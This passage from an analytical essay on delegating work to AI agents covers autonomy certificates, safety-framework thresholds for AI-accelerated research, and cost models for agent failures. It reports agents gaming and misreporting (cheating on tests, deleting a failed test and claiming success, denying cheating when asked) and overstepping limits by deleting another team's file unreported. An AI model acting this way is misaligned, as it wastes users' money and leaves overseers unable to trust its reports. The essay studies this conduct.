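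Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours with the 42 minutes that its longest turns lasted at the time. Anthropic warns that the time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, while the 42 minutes is how long the model ran. The delegation rule gives another reason for caution, since a 50% success rate justifies independence only if a failure does no more harm than a success does good.

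Better evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff evidently needed to help less, but this doesn't show that they were still helping too much.

### Can anyone tell beforehand when an agent will fail?

Users would have less need for a profile if they or the agent could recognise the tasks the agent was likely to get wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty.

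Many of these stops were ordinary questions, though. In 35% of them, Claude Code offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for a missing password or other access. An agent can ask such questions without expecting to fail. Users' interruptions are also weak evidence that users foresee problems. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which suggests that they had noticed a problem already under way.

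Anthropic didn't check whether the questions and interruptions came in the sessions that would otherwise have failed. A direct test would be to ask the user and the agent to estimate the chance of success before each task, then compare their estimates with the results. The statistical predictor that Zhou and colleagues built from the demands of each question predicted success fairly well, but only on self-contained questions.

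### Can one certificate cover unlike tasks?

An organisation has to set permissions before it knows exactly what its staff will ask for. Feng and colleagues propose that it rely on *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer.

To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, perhaps a government agency or a nonprofit such as METR, would then run its own private tests. The certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool for editing a database, for instance, it would have to renew the certificate.

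This makes a certificate much more specific than a level alone, but it still leaves out the task. The agent in the table above could sort folders and change bank details with the same tools on the same computer. Nobody would check the changes to bank details if the certificate let the agent act alone, and somebody would have to check the folder sorting too if it required approval for everything.

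One certificate can cover unlike tasks if it certifies a control that works the same way in all of them. Software that blocks every payment until a person agrees works the same way whatever the payment is for. An agent that decides for itself when to ask is harder to certify. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential, and this may depend on the task. For example, an agent might always ask before a bank transfer but not before editing a spreadsheet that the company uses to calculate wages.

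A certificate could instead pair each level with a class of tasks, much as a carmaker pairs a driving level with an operational design domain. The developer could also offer two versions of the agent, one without access to the payment system, and certify them separately.

In either case, the organisation would still have to find out how well the agent works. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. That is a reasonable way to assign controls, but the levels do not account for the agent's competence.

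Organisations may not find the results they need in published tests. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, 2026) examined 1,304 papers with the help of a language model whose judgements experts had validated. They looked for benchmarks that test realistic public-sector tasks, link them into whole processes, and report cost and fairness as well as success. None met all their criteria. The standard is demanding, and a public agency could combine several benchmarks that each meet part of it. But testing whole processes seems important. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research that blames earlier failures of automated government, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, on too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

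Permissions also need regular review. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% the following May. An organisation that required a 50% success rate for such work should have refused it to Claude in November but allowed it in May, while one that required 90% would have had no reason to stop refusing it.

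### Where safety teams draw the line

Regulators and companies' safety teams need to know when an agent has become capable enough to require new safeguards. Leading AI companies set thresholds for this in frontier safety frameworks, which describe what a company will do if its models develop certain dangerous abilities. The frameworks generally treat each danger separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, assesses uncontrolled AI research and self-replication as distinct risks. Averaging a model's abilities into one score would make little sense, because a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if it were bad at hacking.

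Feng and colleagues object that many of these thresholds depend only on whether an agent can complete a task by itself. An agent that can earn money with no help would cross such a threshold, but one that needs a person to click "approve" once would not, although the two are almost equally risky if anybody is willing to click.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research avoids this problem because it is based on the effect of AI instead of its independence, so it doesn't matter how often people step in. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

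In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

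METR staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

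METR's main public evidence is a single score, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A single score suits this threshold because the threshold is about overall progress. But the score comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it can't show whether models are improving as quickly at choosing what to research.

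Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has now crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

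An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide margin doesn't settle whether the true figure is above 2, but a safety team doesn't need to be sure before it acts. If missing a true figure above 2 would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the team should act once the chance of such a figure exceeds 10%. METR's figures imply a much higher chance than that.

Cotra's argument also suggests that this threshold gives a late warning. AI progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Better methods depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, AI must speed up the researchers' work by a factor of four to nine. Cotra's best guess is about ten, because new ideas get harder to find. The calculation relies on a very simple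 model of research. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

If Cotra is roughly right, agents may transform some parts of research well before overall progress doubles. A safety team should therefore also track how well agents do particular parts of research, as OpenAI does with its figures for each type of work.

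### Two agents with the same success rate

An agent's conduct can matter as much as its competence. Suppose two agents both succeed at 95% of tasks worth €20 each. The first reports its failures, and each costs €20 to put right. The second hides them, and each costs €400 by the time somebody finds it. Delegating a task to the first agent gains €18 on average, while delegating it to the second loses €1. Hiding failures raises the success rate an agent needs to break even from 50% to just over 95%.

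Real agents differ greatly in this respect. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks when they work as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Because the rates vary so much among Google's own models, buyers can't judge a model's conduct by who made it.

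In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A test that measured only free space would have counted the run as a success, so a profile of success rates could make this agent look better than one that left the file alone.

Cheating can greatly inflate success rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. The models passed 41.5% on average, but only 26.1% when passes that involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions, were excluded. Strict instructions and a threat of disqualification reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some of the instructions increased cheating in four models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's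 AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

Hacking challenges may lead agents to cheat more often than office work does. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the conversion was complete. A 2% rate may be tolerable for a prototype, but not for software that controls a medical device.

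Gray Swan's cheating rate is itself a single rating, averaged over 25 scenarios. A model with a rate of 8% might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in two and never in the rest. In the second case, a company that knew which two scenarios they were could avoid giving the model similar tasks.

A single rating would be more useful if an agent's conduct carried over from one task to another. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that it does, even when the stakes rise. If so, testers could learn how an agent would behave in dangerous situations from cheap, harmless ones. They could check this by testing whether the models that cheat most at trivial tasks also cheat most at realistic simulations of serious ones.

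### Are rules for each task too complicated?

The main objection to setting an agent's independence task by task is that people won't follow the rules. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and few of them would consult a table before every request. They might approve everything without looking, or turn approvals off.

A company could avoid this by sorting tasks into a few broad classes. Agents might act alone when mistakes would do little harm and be easy to undo, ask before spending money or contacting customers, and never change bank details or passwords. Any other task would need approval by default.

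The earlier figures show how much such classes might be worth. If the three tasks are equally common, having a person approve everything the agent does brings in about €8.70 per task. Letting the agent sort folders alone, requiring approval for invoices and leaving bank details to a person brings in about €10.70. This gain is fairly small, and mistakes can cancel it. If staff wrongly let the agent change bank details alone more than about 8% of the time, the company would do better to approve everything. A simple rule can therefore work better than a more precise one that people often misapply, especially if the simple rule is cautious.

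Software can prevent many of these mistakes by enforcing the classes. A payment system can block any change to bank details that comes from an agent, whatever the user has clicked. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would also interrupt people rarely. In Anthropic's study, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so an agent would have to stop about once every 125 actions.

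That figure comes from Claude's own classifications, and the sample contains many small code edits, so approvals would probably be more frequent in customer service. Some reversible actions also cause harm. For example, a company can restore a deleted price list but may already have sold goods at the wrong price. Still, Anthropic advises regulators not to require a person to approve every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Feng and colleagues similarly worry that people who have to approve too much may stop reading what they approve.
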